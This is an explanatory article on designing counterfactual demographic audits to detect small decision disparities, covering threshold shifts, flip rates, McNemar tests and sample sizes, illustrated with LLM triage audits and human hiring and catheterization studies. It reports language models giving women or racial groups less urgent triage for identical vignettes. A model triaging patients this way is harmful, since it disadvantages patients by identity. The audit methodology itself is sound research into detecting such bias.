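# Statistical design of counterfactual demographic audits for small decision disparities

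## Counterfactual pairs and decision thresholds

A counterfactual demographic audit tests for unequal treatment by showing a decision-maker the same case twice, with a different patient identity each time, and comparing the two decisions. Labor economists first used the idea on employers, sending out résumés that matched in everything but the name and counting the call-backs. Auditors now apply it to large language models because hospitals have begun trying them out for medical decisions, and because these models were trained on text from a health system with documented racial and sex disparities.

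A *case* is the clinical story that stays fixed, and a *vignette* is that story with one identity filled in. Two vignettes of the same case that differ only in the stated or implied identity form a *counterfactual pair*. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, built 9,346 such pairs from the emergency records of a Boston hospital. Each vignette gave a first name, age and gender, then the complaint, vital signs, history and medications, and ended with a request for a triage level. To make the second vignette of a pair, they changed the gender word, drew a new name from a pool for the other gender and the same race, and left every clinical field unchanged.

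With more than two identities, the auditor picks a *reference group* and compares every other identity with it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) gave each patient one of eight identities (four races, two sexes) and used White men as the reference group.

### The Emergency Severity Index

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency when they arrive. About 94% of emergency departments in the United States do it with the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out four questions for the nurse to answer in order:

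1. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention right now? If so, level 1.
2. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused or in severe pain or distress? If so, level 2.
3. How many kinds of resource (laboratory tests, imaging, intravenous drugs and so on) will the patient need? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, none means level 5.
4. Are the vital signs dangerous? For an adult, that means a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or an oxygen saturation below 92%. Any of these sends the nurse back to reconsider, and may move the patient from level 3 to level 2.

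Oxygen saturation is the share of the blood's hemoglobin that carries oxygen, and a clip on the finger measures it. In one of the handbook's practice cases, a 57-year-old arrives after several days of coughing, with a saturation of 90% and 26 breaths a minute, and the nurse should move the patient up to level 2. But nurses can use judgment in applying the limits. Another practice patient has abdominal pain and a heart rate of 102, just over the limit, with everything else normal, and stays at level 3. Because nurses have this discretion, a patient's identity could affect the decision without anyone openly breaking a rule.

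### A threshold shift of 0.2 points

Suppose a model recommends immediate assessment when oxygen saturation falls below 92.0% for patients in group A and below 91.8% for patients in group B. Patients in group B have to be slightly sicker to get the same recommendation. The *threshold shift* is the difference in the severity at which the two groups get the same decision. Here it is 0.2 percentage points.

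A counterfactual pair reveals this shift only when the saturation is at least 91.8% and below 92.0%. At 84%, for example, the model recommends immediate assessment for both patients, and at 98% for neither. If an auditor spreads 200 cases evenly between 88% and 96%, about five fall between the two cut-offs. If the auditor writes only textbook emergencies and sore throats, none do, and none would even if the shift were ten times as large. An audit that gives saturations in whole percentages, as the handbook's practice cases do, would never reveal this shift however many pairs it contained, because 91% is below both cut-offs and 92% is below neither.

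This definition of unequal treatment comes from research on policing. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) models a police officer who estimates the probability *p* that a driver is carrying contraband and searches the car when *p* reaches a threshold *t*. If officers use a lower *t* for one race than for another, they are by definition discriminating against the first group.

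Comparing how often officers search each group would be easier, but it can identify the wrong group as the victim of discrimination. Simoiu and colleagues give an invented example in which officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These rates fit search thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue, but they fit 30% for red and 25% for blue equally well if risk varies more among blue drivers. The same rates are therefore consistent with discrimination against either group. Rates can also mislead because officers see things that researchers don't. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) gives the example of evasive behavior, which may be a good sign of contraband and more common in one group.

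*A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) finds a similar pattern in medicine. It fits intensive care admission thresholds separately by race to records from MIMIC, a database from the same Boston hospital. The fitted threshold, the risk of death at which doctors admit a patient, was lower for Black patients (3.9%) than for White patients (4.7%). This suggests a less strict standard for Black patients, even though doctors admitted a smaller share of them (4.3% versus 7.4%). These thresholds depend on the statistical model's assumptions about how sick each group was. A counterfactual pair doesn't need these assumptions, because both vignettes describe the same illness.

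### Random answers

So far the imaginary model has applied its cut-offs exactly. Real language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same vignette can get a different decision on a second run. Each vignette then has a probability of the decision. Plotted against oxygen saturation, that probability follows an S-shaped curve, near 1 for very sick patients and near 0 for healthy ones. One simple formula for such a curve is

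P(s) = 1 / (1 + e^((s − t)/w))

where *s* is the saturation, *t* is the group's threshold (now the saturation at which the probability is one half) and *w* sets how gradual the change is. A threshold shift slides the whole curve sideways and leaves its shape alone. With *w* set at 0.5 points, purely for illustration, the two groups' chances of immediate assessment are:

| Oxygen saturation | Group A (t = 92.0) | Group B (t = 91.8) | Difference in percentage points |
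|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 99.97% | 99.95% | 0.02 |
| 90% | 98.2% | 97.3% | 0.9 |
| 91% | 88.1% | 83.2% | 4.9 |
| 92% | 50.0% | 40.1% | 9.9 |
| 93% | 11.9% | 8.3% | 3.6 |
| 95% | 0.25% | 0.17% | 0.08 |

Randomness makes whole-number cases informative, but it adds no signal overall. The area between the two curves equals the threshold shift whatever the value of *w*, so over cases spread evenly from 88% to 96% the average difference is still 0.2/8, or 2.5 percentage points, the same as five cases in 200. Randomness replaces a guaranteed difference in a few cases with a slight difference in probability across many, and the auditor sees only a yes or a no from each run, not the probabilities.

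Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, provides an example of how uninformative the ends of the curve are. Wong gave three models the same description of a two-week headache with blurred vision and morning nausea, changing only the patient's age and sex, and ran each combination 30 times. At age 25, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 29 of 30 men to the emergency room but only 2 of 30 women, although its severity scores stayed between 7 and 8 out of 10 across all the patients. It mostly diagnosed the young women with a condition that doctors often manage outside the hospital. At age 38, it still gave 26 of 30 women that diagnosis but sent every patient of either sex to the emergency room, so an audit of this model that tested only 38-year-olds would have found no disparity in emergency room referrals.

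### Flip rate and signed difference

A pair whose two decisions differ is a *discordant pair*. There are two ways to summarize a set of pairs, and they can disagree badly. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs that are discordant, whichever way they differ. The *signed difference* is the rate of the decision for one group minus the rate for the reference group on the same cases. Take ten pairs, with "yes" for immediate assessment:

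| Pair | Reference group | Comparison group | Who gets the "yes" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | |
| 2 | yes | no | reference |
| 3 | no | yes | comparison |
| 4 | no | no | |
| 5 | yes | no | reference |
| 6 | no | yes | comparison |
| 7 | yes | yes | |
| 8 | yes | no | reference |
| 9 | no | yes | comparison |
| 10 | no | no | |

The flip rate can fall while the disparity between groups grows. Six of the ten pairs are discordant, so the flip rate is 60%, but each group gets five "yes" answers, so the signed difference is zero. If the comparison patient's answers in pairs 3, 6 and 9 changed to "no", the flip rate would halve to 30% and the signed difference would become minus 30 percentage points.

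Young and Matthews found this pattern in their triage audit, where a flip meant any change in the severity level. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super flipped on 43.8% of pairs, but the flips nearly balanced, with 92 giving the woman the less urgent level for every 100 that gave it to the man. DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped on only 12.0% of pairs, but those flips gave the woman the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man. The net excess was roughly 4 pairs in 100 against women for DeepSeek-V3.1 and about 2 in 100 against men for Nemotron-3-Super. Ranking the two models by flip rate would therefore put them in the wrong order for systematic disadvantage.

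For small shifts the flip rate has a further weakness, which Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, worked out exactly. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities of a yes for the two vignettes of a pair, with one run of each. The chance of a flip is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The bracket contains the rates at which each vignette would disagree with a second run of itself. The effect of identity enters only through the last term, which is squared, so a difference of 0.1 in probability adds just 0.01 to the flip rate. In the oxygen example, at a saturation of 92%, the threshold shift doesn't change the flip rate at all. The probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, and the pair flips half the time, just as it would if there were no shift and both probabilities were 0.50. The shift does change the signed difference, by ten percentage points.

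### Where flips come from

Chance is one source of differences between the answers to a pair. Auditors can measure the size of these chance differences, the *noise floor*, by running an unchanged prompt again. They can also remove some of them by using the same sampling seed, the number that fixes a model's random draws, for both vignettes in a pair, as Young and Matthews did in their pain audit.

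A model may also respond to wording, such as an extra phrase, a rare word or a change in length, regardless of what the phrase means. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) compares a baseline vignette with versions that add a block of "Additional Patient Context" containing one phrase about the patient. Because the models ran without random sampling, the paper attributes any shift to the added context, but the extra block itself could account for some of it. Bellibatlu and colleagues made a similar mistake in an early design, where only some vignettes mentioned limited English. They corrected it by giving every vignette a language entry of equal length. They also added control vignettes that mention the patient's eye color or an invented nationality, along with an exact repeat of the original. They count a demographic difference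 as credible only to the extent that it exceeds the largest difference among these controls.

Only the remaining difference can come from the demographic cue, and even that difference is a response to a particular name or label, which may convey more than the group the auditor intended.

### Intervals, p-values and power

A *confidence interval* is a range of values for the true quantity that fit the data reasonably well. A method that produces 95% intervals captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For DeepSeek-V3.1's ratio of 2.15, the interval ran from 1.90 to 2.44, well above 1.0, the ratio that would mean balance. A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if identity made no difference. Under that assumption, each discordant pair is equally likely to point either way, so four discordant pairs all pointing the same way have a p-value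 of 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, which an audit with four discordant pairs cannot reach. *Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits in which identity raised the probability of a decision by 10 percentage points in every case, with one run per vignette and a test of the direction of the discordant pairs. The test detected the effect in 0.4% of audits with 16 cases, 15% with 50, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300.

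An auditor who runs 50 cases and finds no difference has learned very little about a shift of that size. The interval estimate is more informative than the finding of no difference alone. In the first of the two studies in their pain audit, Young and Matthews found no difference that remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but they noted that their data could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

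The signed test can miss disparities that cancel out across cases. When Bellibatlu and colleagues raised the probability by 10 points in half the cases and lowered it by 10 points in the other half, the test rejected equality in at most 5% of audits, even with 300 cases. A model that undertreats women with chest pain and overtreats women with headaches could therefore pass. An auditor who suspects this pattern has to analyze each kind of case separately or run each vignette many times.

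### When a different threshold is correct

Some differences in threshold are clinically justified. The Emergency Severity Index sets heart rate limits by age, so a rate of 150 is too high for an adult but acceptable for a six-month-old, whose limit is 180. A pregnant patient with a systolic blood pressure above 150 goes to level 2 even without other symptoms. Someone with advanced lung disease may have a normal oxygen saturation of 90% or 91% at home, so a reading of 91% is less concerning in that patient than in others. In each case, the accepted criterion depends on the patient's age or condition. In the example of 92.0% and 91.8%, however, the criterion sets the same limit for both groups, and the model acts at a lower saturation for one of them.

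Auditors have to draw this line before they see results. Young and Matthews kept 22 vignettes out of their triage pairs because the complaint, such as a testicular or pregnancy-related problem, made no sense for the other sex. Bellibatlu and colleagues list in advance which direction of difference is medically defensible for a given attribute and decision, and exempt only that direction. For patients with limited English, they accept earlier follow-up and more referrals, but not the reverse. They allow no exemption for type of insurance when the decision concerns pain relief or urgency, and none for age, since doctors can harm old patients by underrating their urgency or escalating care at the end of life. These are the researchers' own judgments, and no clinician has ruled on them.

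The results for Wong's headache patients are harder to interpret. For young women, the models favored a diagnosis of idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which is raised pressure in the skull without a tumor and is five to nine times as common in women as in men. The models may therefore have applied the same threshold to everybody but estimated a lower risk for women. Economists call this *statistical discrimination*, as distinct from applying a different threshold to one group. Simoiu and colleagues designed their test to detect only different thresholds. An auditor can't distinguish the two explanations from the decisions in a counterfactual pair alone, because both shift the curve sideways. Wong could see the change in diagnosis only because the prompt required a diagnosis alongside the recommendation.

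Wong argues that the lower urgency was wrong anyway, because the condition can permanently destroy eyesight and the symptoms call for urgent investigation whatever the cause. That seems right, since a patient's sex can change the list of likely diagnoses without making it safe to wait. But Wong did not have clinicians judge the same vignettes, so could not establish whether the men's or the women's referral rate was closer to correct.

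## Experiments on human decision-makers

Researchers compared decisions about matched patients and matched job applicants long before language models existed, and the main disputes over how to interpret such comparisons come from that work. *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians’ Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (Schulman, Berlin and colleagues, 1999) describes the best-known medical experiment. In it, 720 primary care physicians watched a filmed interview with a patient who had chest pain, then decided whether to refer the patient for catheterization, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart to examine it.

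### Filmed patients with chest pain

Eight actors played the patients, one for each combination of race (Black or White), sex and age (55 or 70). They wore identical gowns, read the scripts word for word and made the same hand movements. The three scripts described different kinds of pain, from definite angina (pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart muscle) to pain that probably had another cause. The researchers also varied the patient's risk factors, such as smoking and cholesterol, and the result of a stress test (a heart scan during exercise). Combining all these factors gave 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 144 vignettes, and five physicians saw each one.

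Each physician saw only one vignette. The researchers had told them only that the study concerned clinical decisions, and a physician who watched a Black woman and then a White man describe the same symptoms would probably have guessed that it was about race and sex. The drawback is that the answers being compared come from different physicians, 180 for each combination of race and sex, and these groups can differ by chance. In this study, chance produced an imbalance in which women made up 41% of the physicians who saw a Black woman but only 27 to 30% of those in the other groups. Adjusting for the physicians' characteristics did not change the main results.

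The researchers had calculated that 288 physicians would give them 80% power to detect a difference of 15 percentage points. Physicians referred 90.6% of White patients and 84.7% of Black patients, a difference of 5.9 points. The rates for men and women were also 90.6% and 84.7%, respectively. Even with all 720 physicians, the study had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

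### The odds ratio of 0.6

Schulman and colleagues reported the racial difference as an odds ratio of 0.6. The odds of referral are the number of patients referred divided by the number not referred. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Referred | 326 | 305 |
| Not referred | 34 | 55 |
| Referral rate | 90.6% | 84.7% |
| Odds of referral | 9.59 | 5.55 |

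The odds ratio is 5.55/9.59, or 0.58. The *risk ratio*, which compares the rates, is 305/326, or 0.94. The signed difference is minus 5.8 percentage points. Journalists mistook the odds ratio for a risk ratio and wrote that physicians were 40% less likely to refer Black patients and women, when the true reduction was 6%. California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH*, a digest of press coverage, printed the 40% figure a few lines above the rates that contradict it.

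Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and H. Gilbert Welch objected in the same journal that July. Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999) explains that an odds ratio greatly exaggerates a difference in rates when most patients get the treatment. In an even clearer example from Schulman's data, physicians recommended a stress test for 97.8% of Black patients and 93.3% of White patients. That difference is smaller than the one in referrals and favors Black rather than White patients, but its odds ratio is 3.1 because physicians recommended the test for nearly all patients of both races.

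Still, the odds ratio is useful in audits of thresholds because it measures the shift between the two groups' curves relative to the curves' width. On the S-shaped curves of the oxygen example, the odds of immediate assessment for group B are e^(−0.2/0.5), or 0.67, times the odds for group A at every saturation. The signed difference depends on how sick the patients are, so it describes the disparity for a particular set of patients. Readers can work out either measure if the auditor publishes both groups' rates.

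### Black women

Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch also pointed out that physicians had referred White men, White women and Black men at the same rate, 91%. They gave a lower rate of 78% for Black women, although the published figures imply 142 of 180, or 79%. Black women made up half the Black patients and half the women, so their shortfall of 21 referrals appeared as both a race effect and a sex effect. Relative to White men, the signed difference was minus 12 points for Black women and zero for White women and Black men.

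This reading also has weaknesses. A test of whether Black women's rate differed from what separate effects of race and sex would predict gave a p-value of 0.06. Only two actresses, one for each age, played all the Black women. If physicians responded badly to something in those two performances, it would look like an effect of being a Black woman, no matter how many physicians took part. Schulman and colleagues had the physicians rate each patient's personality, and adjusting for the ratings made no difference, but the ratings cover only the traits on the questionnaire. An audit that represents a group with one or two first names has the same problem.

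The Dartmouth physicians' remaining objection was that catheterization isn't always the best care. Schulman had told reporters that all the patients should have been referred. If he was right, physicians failed one in five Black women and one in ten of the others; if not, some of the others were referred for a needless procedure. Referral rates alone can't show which is true. The journal's editors took responsibility for the exaggerated coverage, California Healthline reported, while the president of the Association of Black Cardiologists replied that the gap for Black women mattered however it was described. Both had a point, since a fall from 91% to 79% is far less than 40% but still large for patients who described identical symptoms.

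The choice of cases probably made the difference look smaller. Every patient had a positive stress test, after which physicians estimated the chance of serious coronary disease at about 87% on average. Most of the vignettes were therefore well above the point at which physicians refer, and neither the risk factors nor the type of stress-test result detectably changed the referral rate. If the cases had been borderline, with physicians referring half the White patients, the same odds ratio would have meant referring about 37% of the Black patients, a gap of 13 points instead of 6.

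### The Heckman and Siegelman critique

Testing at only one level of severity can also produce a gap even when decision-makers hold both groups to the same standard. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman made this argument about hiring experiments in 1993, and Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012) sets out the mathematics. Suppose an employer interviews an applicant if the quality visible on the résumé, *x*, plus the quality it doesn't show exceeds a threshold *c*. The researcher makes *x* the same for both groups. The employer believes that the hidden quality is also the same on average, but that it varies more among White applicants.

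An applicant with a weak résumé can clear the threshold only if the hidden part is unusually good, and employers expect that more often of White applicants. An applicant with a strong résumé fails only if the hidden part is unusually bad, and employers expect that more often of White applicants as well. If the hidden part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance of an interview is

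Φ((x − c)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With *c* = 0, and with the spreads from Neumark's simulations (σ = 1.5 for White applicants and 1 for Black applicants), employers who don't discriminate at all produce these interview rates:

| Résumé strength (x − c) | White applicants | Black applicants | Signed difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 9% | 2% | −7 |
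| −1 | 25% | 16% | −9 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 75% | 84% | +9 |
| 2 | 91% | 98% | +7 |

Researchers studying the same employers will report discrimination against Black applicants if they send weak résumés and against White applicants if they send strong ones. They can also miss real discrimination. Suppose employers mark down every Black applicant by 0.5. At a résumé strength of 1.5, White applicants have a Φ(1.5/1.5) chance of success and Black applicants have a Φ((1.5 − 0.5)/1) chance. Both equal 84%, so the researchers find no gap.

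Unlike a threshold shift, a difference in spread makes one group's curve flatter, so the two curves cross. Schulman's referral rates fit either explanation. With a single threshold for all patients, the rates would be 91% and 79% if physicians' judgments of Black women were about 1.6 times as spread out as their judgments of everyone else. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, but cases from only one side of the threshold cannot rule it out. Schulman and colleagues adjusted for the physicians' estimates of the probability of disease, but this doesn't help, because an average estimate doesn't show how spread out the judgments are.

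Neumark considers a gap that comes from spread alone to be mostly an artifact, since it depends on the narrow range of résumés the researcher chose, and he knows of no legal literature that treats it as discrimination. But in a hospital where most patients resemble the strong cases, a flatter curve for Black women means fewer referrals for them, whatever the cause. The size of the harm depends on the *target population*, the patients to whom the finding is meant to apply.

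### Neumark's correction

The way to separate the two explanations is to vary the quality of the résumés. When the hidden part varies a lot, a better résumé makes less difference to the chance of an interview, so the response to quality reveals the spread. Take the employers who mark Black applicants down by 0.5, and send them résumés of strength −1 and 1:

1. White applicants get interviews 25% and 75% of the time. These rates correspond to −0.67 and 0.67 on the standard bell curve, a rise of 1.33.
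2. Black applicants get interviews 7% and 69% of the time, which correspond to −1.5 and 0.5, a rise of 2.
3. The spread for Black applicants is therefore 1.33/2, or 0.67, times the spread for White applicants.
4. Multiplying the Black applicants' positions by 0.67 puts them on the White applicants' scale, at −1.0 and 0.33. Both are now 0.33 below the White applicants' positions. In the original units that is 0.33 × 1.5, or 0.5, which is the markdown.

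The calculation assumes that employers apply a threshold and that the hidden part follows a bell curve or another specified shape. It also assumes that each résumé item adds the same amount to an applicant's perceived quality in both groups, which is the easiest assumption to doubt. If employers give Black applicants less credit for a degree, the weaker response will look like a wider spread. A researcher with several résumé items can partly check this, because a difference in spread should shrink the effect of every item by the same factor. In Neumark's simulations that broke this assumption, the method still found no discrimination when there was none, but it overestimated discrimination when it was present.

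Neumark tried the method on data from Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's 2004 experiment, which sent employers résumés with distinctively Black or White names. The ordinary analysis of 4,784 résumés gave a gap of 3.0 percentage points against Black names, with a *standard error* (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 0.6. After the correction, the part of the gap due to how employers valued applicants ranged from 5.4 to 8.6 points, depending on which controls and applicants the analysis included.

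Neumark calls this stronger evidence of discrimination. The corrected estimates are larger than the ordinary one, but their standard errors are about 4 points, so they lie only 1.4 to 2.3 standard errors from zero, compared with 5 for the ordinary estimate. The difference in spread that motivated the correction could easily have arisen by chance.

An auditor looking for a small disparity can rarely accept such a loss of precision. When severity is a number the auditor can set, such as oxygen saturation, the auditor can lose less precision by spacing cases evenly across the whole sloping part of both curves. The gaps that come from spread then cancel out, as they do in the table of interview rates, and the average signed difference reflects only the threshold shift.

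### A gap of two percentage points

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, measured a gap about a third the size of the 6-point gap in Schulman's main comparison. They sent 83,643 fictitious applications for 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. Employers contacted 25.1% of the White applicants and 23.0% of the Black applicants within 30 days. The estimated gap was 2.05 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.17 and a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 2.4.

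The gap again looks different as a ratio than in percentage points. Kline and colleagues found a gap equal to 9% of the contact rate for Black applicants. They cite earlier experiments by Nunley and colleagues and by Agan and Starr in which it was 17% and 23%, respectively. In percentage points, those gaps were 2.6 and 2.4, not much larger than the one Kline and colleagues found. The earlier ratios were higher mainly because employers contacted fewer applicants of either race.

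Kline and colleagues sent 83,643 applications, but about 4,500 in the same design would have given 80% power to detect the average gap, since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Much of the design's efficiency came from sending Black and White applicants to the same jobs, which canceled out differences between employers. If every application had gone to a separate job, the standard error would have been about 0.30 instead of 0.17, and the study would have needed three times as many applications for the same precision.

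Identifying which companies discriminated required the large sample. The average company received 774 applications, which gives a standard error of roughly 1.8 points, so the study would usually miss a 2-point gap at a single company. An audit of one language model is closer to an audit of one company than to the average over 108.

The true racial gap also varied widely across companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that allows about 5% of the companies identified to be mistakes. The gap between men and women averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies, because some favored men and others favored women. The penalty for a Black name was 1.4 points larger for women than for men, the same direction as in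 Schulman's experiment, though in a very different setting.

### Planning a matched audit

The two expected rates aren't enough to predict the power of an audit like this. *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies* (Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson, 2016) works through the problem with data from an experiment on whether a misdemeanor arrest record hurts job applicants. The paper uses McNemar's test, the standard test of the direction of discordant pairs.

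In a hypothetical audit, 200 employers each receive a matched pair of applications and call back 60 applicants from the reference group (30%) and 48 from the comparison group (24%). The difference is 6 percentage points, but its p-value depends on how often employers call back only one applicant in a pair. If employers mostly treat both applicants alike, with 14 calling only the reference applicant and 2 calling only the comparison applicant, the p-value is 0.004. If employers are more erratic, with 40 calling only the reference applicant and 28 only the comparison applicant, it is about 0.18. Vuolo and colleagues warn that power calculations for matched audits are not straightforward, because the sample-size formula requires the expected share of these discordant pairs, which researchers seldom know before they collect data.

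### Models in place of people

Pairing is much easier with a language model than with a physician or an employer. A model that receives each vignette in a new conversation has no memory of the others, so an auditor can show it every version of a case without revealing the purpose of the audit. Schulman and colleagues had to compare different physicians. Kline and colleagues could use the same employer, but they waited a day or two between pairs to avoid detection and gave the two applicants in a pair different work histories and ages. Those differences even out on average but add noise. With a model, the auditor can keep every word the same except the demographic details. The auditor can also measure the noise floor, which helps to predict the share of discordant pairs, an input to Vuolo and colleagues' calculations.

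An auditor of a model also needs cases near the threshold, on both sides of it in case the model's answers are more erratic for one group. The auditor can vary the severity of the cases with almost no effort, whereas Schulman and colleagues had to recruit another physician for every extra answer.

Because the 720 physicians were volunteers at two professional meetings, they were not a representative sample of doctors, but their answers still provide some evidence about doctors in general. Running a model 720 times on one case, by contrast, shows only how that model handles that case. To learn how the model treats patients in general, the auditor has to sample cases, much as Schulman and colleagues sampled physicians.

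## Sample-size calculations for a small threshold shift

An auditor who suspects a threshold shift of 0.2 points of oxygen saturation can calculate in advance how many cases are needed to detect it. Statistical tests compare how often each group gets a decision, so the auditor first has to convert the shift into a signed difference in decision rates.

### From threshold shift to signed difference

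If a model applies its cut-offs of 92.0% and 91.8% exactly, the size of the signed difference, δ, is the share of cases that lie between them:

δ = threshold shift × density of cases near the cut-off

The density is the share of all cases per point of saturation. If the auditor spreads the cases evenly over ten points, each point holds 10% of them, and a shift of 0.2 points changes 0.2 × 10%, or 2%, of decisions. If the auditor concentrates the same cases in four points around the cut-off, the density is 25% per point and the shift changes 5% of decisions. Two audits of the same model can therefore correctly report disparities of 2 and 5 percentage points.

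Random answers barely change these figures. With *w* = 0.5, as in the oxygen example, the four-point spread gives a signed difference of 4.8 percentage points instead of 5. But however tightly the auditor groups the cases, δ cannot exceed the largest vertical gap between the two curves, which is 10 percentage points in this example.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the reference patient gets the decision, and *c* the number in which only the comparison patient does. If identity makes no difference, *b* − *c* should be close to zero, with a typical chance error of √(b + c). The test therefore computes

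z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and finds a significant difference at the 5% level when *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The exact form of the test doesn't rely on a bell curve. It treats every discordant pair as a coin toss and adds up the probabilities of all splits at least as lopsided as the observed one.

The two forms can disagree. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, one fine-tuned model triaged 352 cases with and without an added phrase about the patient. The published percentages imply that a phrase giving the patient's language as English changed the decision in 22 cases, 16 toward less urgency and 6 toward more. That gives *z* = 10/√22 = 2.13 and a p-value of 0.033, but the exact p-value is 0.053. (Any real effect of so neutral a phrase was probably a response to the extra text.)

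Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) happen to use the same split of 16 and 6, from a study of cancer patients, to argue against the exact test in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. They calculated how five versions of the test behave in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. A test at the 5% level should give false positives at most 5% of the time. The exact test's false positive rate rarely exceeded 3%, even with 100 pairs, so it also misses real differences too often. The ordinary test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios but was never above 5.4%.

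They recommend a compromise called the *mid-p* test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-positive rate never went over 5%, and for the split of 16 and 6 it gives a p-value of 0.035. Detecting a difference of 25 percentage points with 80% power took an average of 43 pairs with the mid-p test and 49 with the exact test. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend the exact test for audits of clinical models, but the mid-p test seems the better choice for a small audit, provided the auditor commits to it before seeing the results. With hundreds of discordant pairs, the choice between the two tests hardly matters.

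### The number of pairs

The sample-size formula needs two inputs, the signed difference δ and the share of pairs that are discordant, π. It comes from four steps:

1. Score each pair +1 if only the reference patient gets the decision, −1 if only the comparison patient does, and 0 if both get the same answer. When the reference group is favored, the average score estimates δ.
2. If identity makes no difference, the average over *n* pairs has a standard error of √(π/n). The result is significant when the average is more than *z_a* of these standard errors from zero, where *z_a* is 1.96 for the 5% level.
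3. If there is a true difference δ, the standard error is √((π − δ²)/n). For 80% of audits to reach significance, δ has to exceed the bar set in step 2 by *z_b* of these standard errors, where *z_b* is 0.84.
4. So δ = z_a√(π/n) + z_b√((π − δ²)/n), and solving for *n* gives

n = (z_a√π + z_b√(π − δ²))² / δ²

Zarathu's *McNemar 2 sided* credits the sample-size formula to a 1987 paper by R. J. Connor and gives it as a few lines of R code. When δ is small, *n* is close to 7.85π/δ². Doubling the proportion of discordant pairs, π, therefore doubles the number of pairs required, and halving the signed difference, δ, quadruples it.

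| Signed difference | π = 5% | π = 10% | π = 20% | π = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,850 | 15,700 | 39,200 |
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 3,920 | 9,810 |
| 5 points | 155 | 310 | 625 | 1,570 |

An unpaired design, which shows each case to the model under only one identity, needs far more vignettes. If half of all patients get the decision, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9,800 vignettes per group, or 19,600 in total. The paired design at π = 10% takes 1,960 pairs, or 3,920 vignettes. Pairing helps because both vignettes share the case's severity. If each decision were an independent coin toss, half the pairs would be discordant and pairing would not reduce the number of vignettes needed.

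*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) reached almost the same number by simulation. It compared the accuracy of two language-processing systems on the same test questions, which is the same statistical problem. With a true difference of 2 percentage points and disagreement on 10% of questions, 500 questions gave a power of about 25%, and 2,000 gave nearly 80%.

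### The share of discordant pairs

For the S-shaped curves of the oxygen example, π is close to 2*w* divided by the range of saturations that the cases cover. With *w* = 0.5 and a range of ten points, π is 10%, so detecting the 0.2-point shift takes about 1,960 pairs. With half as much randomness (*w* = 0.25), it would take 980. If the model always gave the same answer to the same vignette, only the shift would produce discordant pairs, so π would equal δ, at 2%, and about 390 pairs would be enough, as long as the saturations had decimals. Randomness at *w* = 0.5 therefore multiplies the number of pairs needed by five. An auditor can offset some of this increase by running each vignette several times.

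Flip rates vary a great deal between models. In the 352-case triage audit, the fine-tuned model's decision changed in 3% to 9% of cases, depending on the added phrase. Nemotron-3-Super's flip rate was 43.8%, and at that rate detecting a 2-point difference takes about 8,600 pairs. Young and Matthews's triage audit, with 9,346 pairs, was one of the few large enough.

Underestimating π, the share of discordant pairs, leaves an audit underpowered if the goal is to detect a given signed difference. An auditor who plans for π = 5% and collects 980 pairs has about a 50% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, instead of 80%, if the true share is 10%. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, an online tool from an Indian veterinary research institute, describes underestimating π as the safe mistake. That is true if the planner instead fixes the ratio between the two kinds of discordant pair, because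 more discordant pairs then imply a larger difference.

Some audits instead aim for a set number of discordant pairs. Bellibatlu and colleagues chose 25. Their main model gave a different answer in 8.7% of repeated runs, so they would expect 25 discordant pairs from about 289 cases (25/0.087). They note that this is an expected count, not a power calculation. By the formula, 289 pairs would be enough to detect a signed difference of about 5 points with 80% power, while detecting a 2-point difference would take about 1,700.

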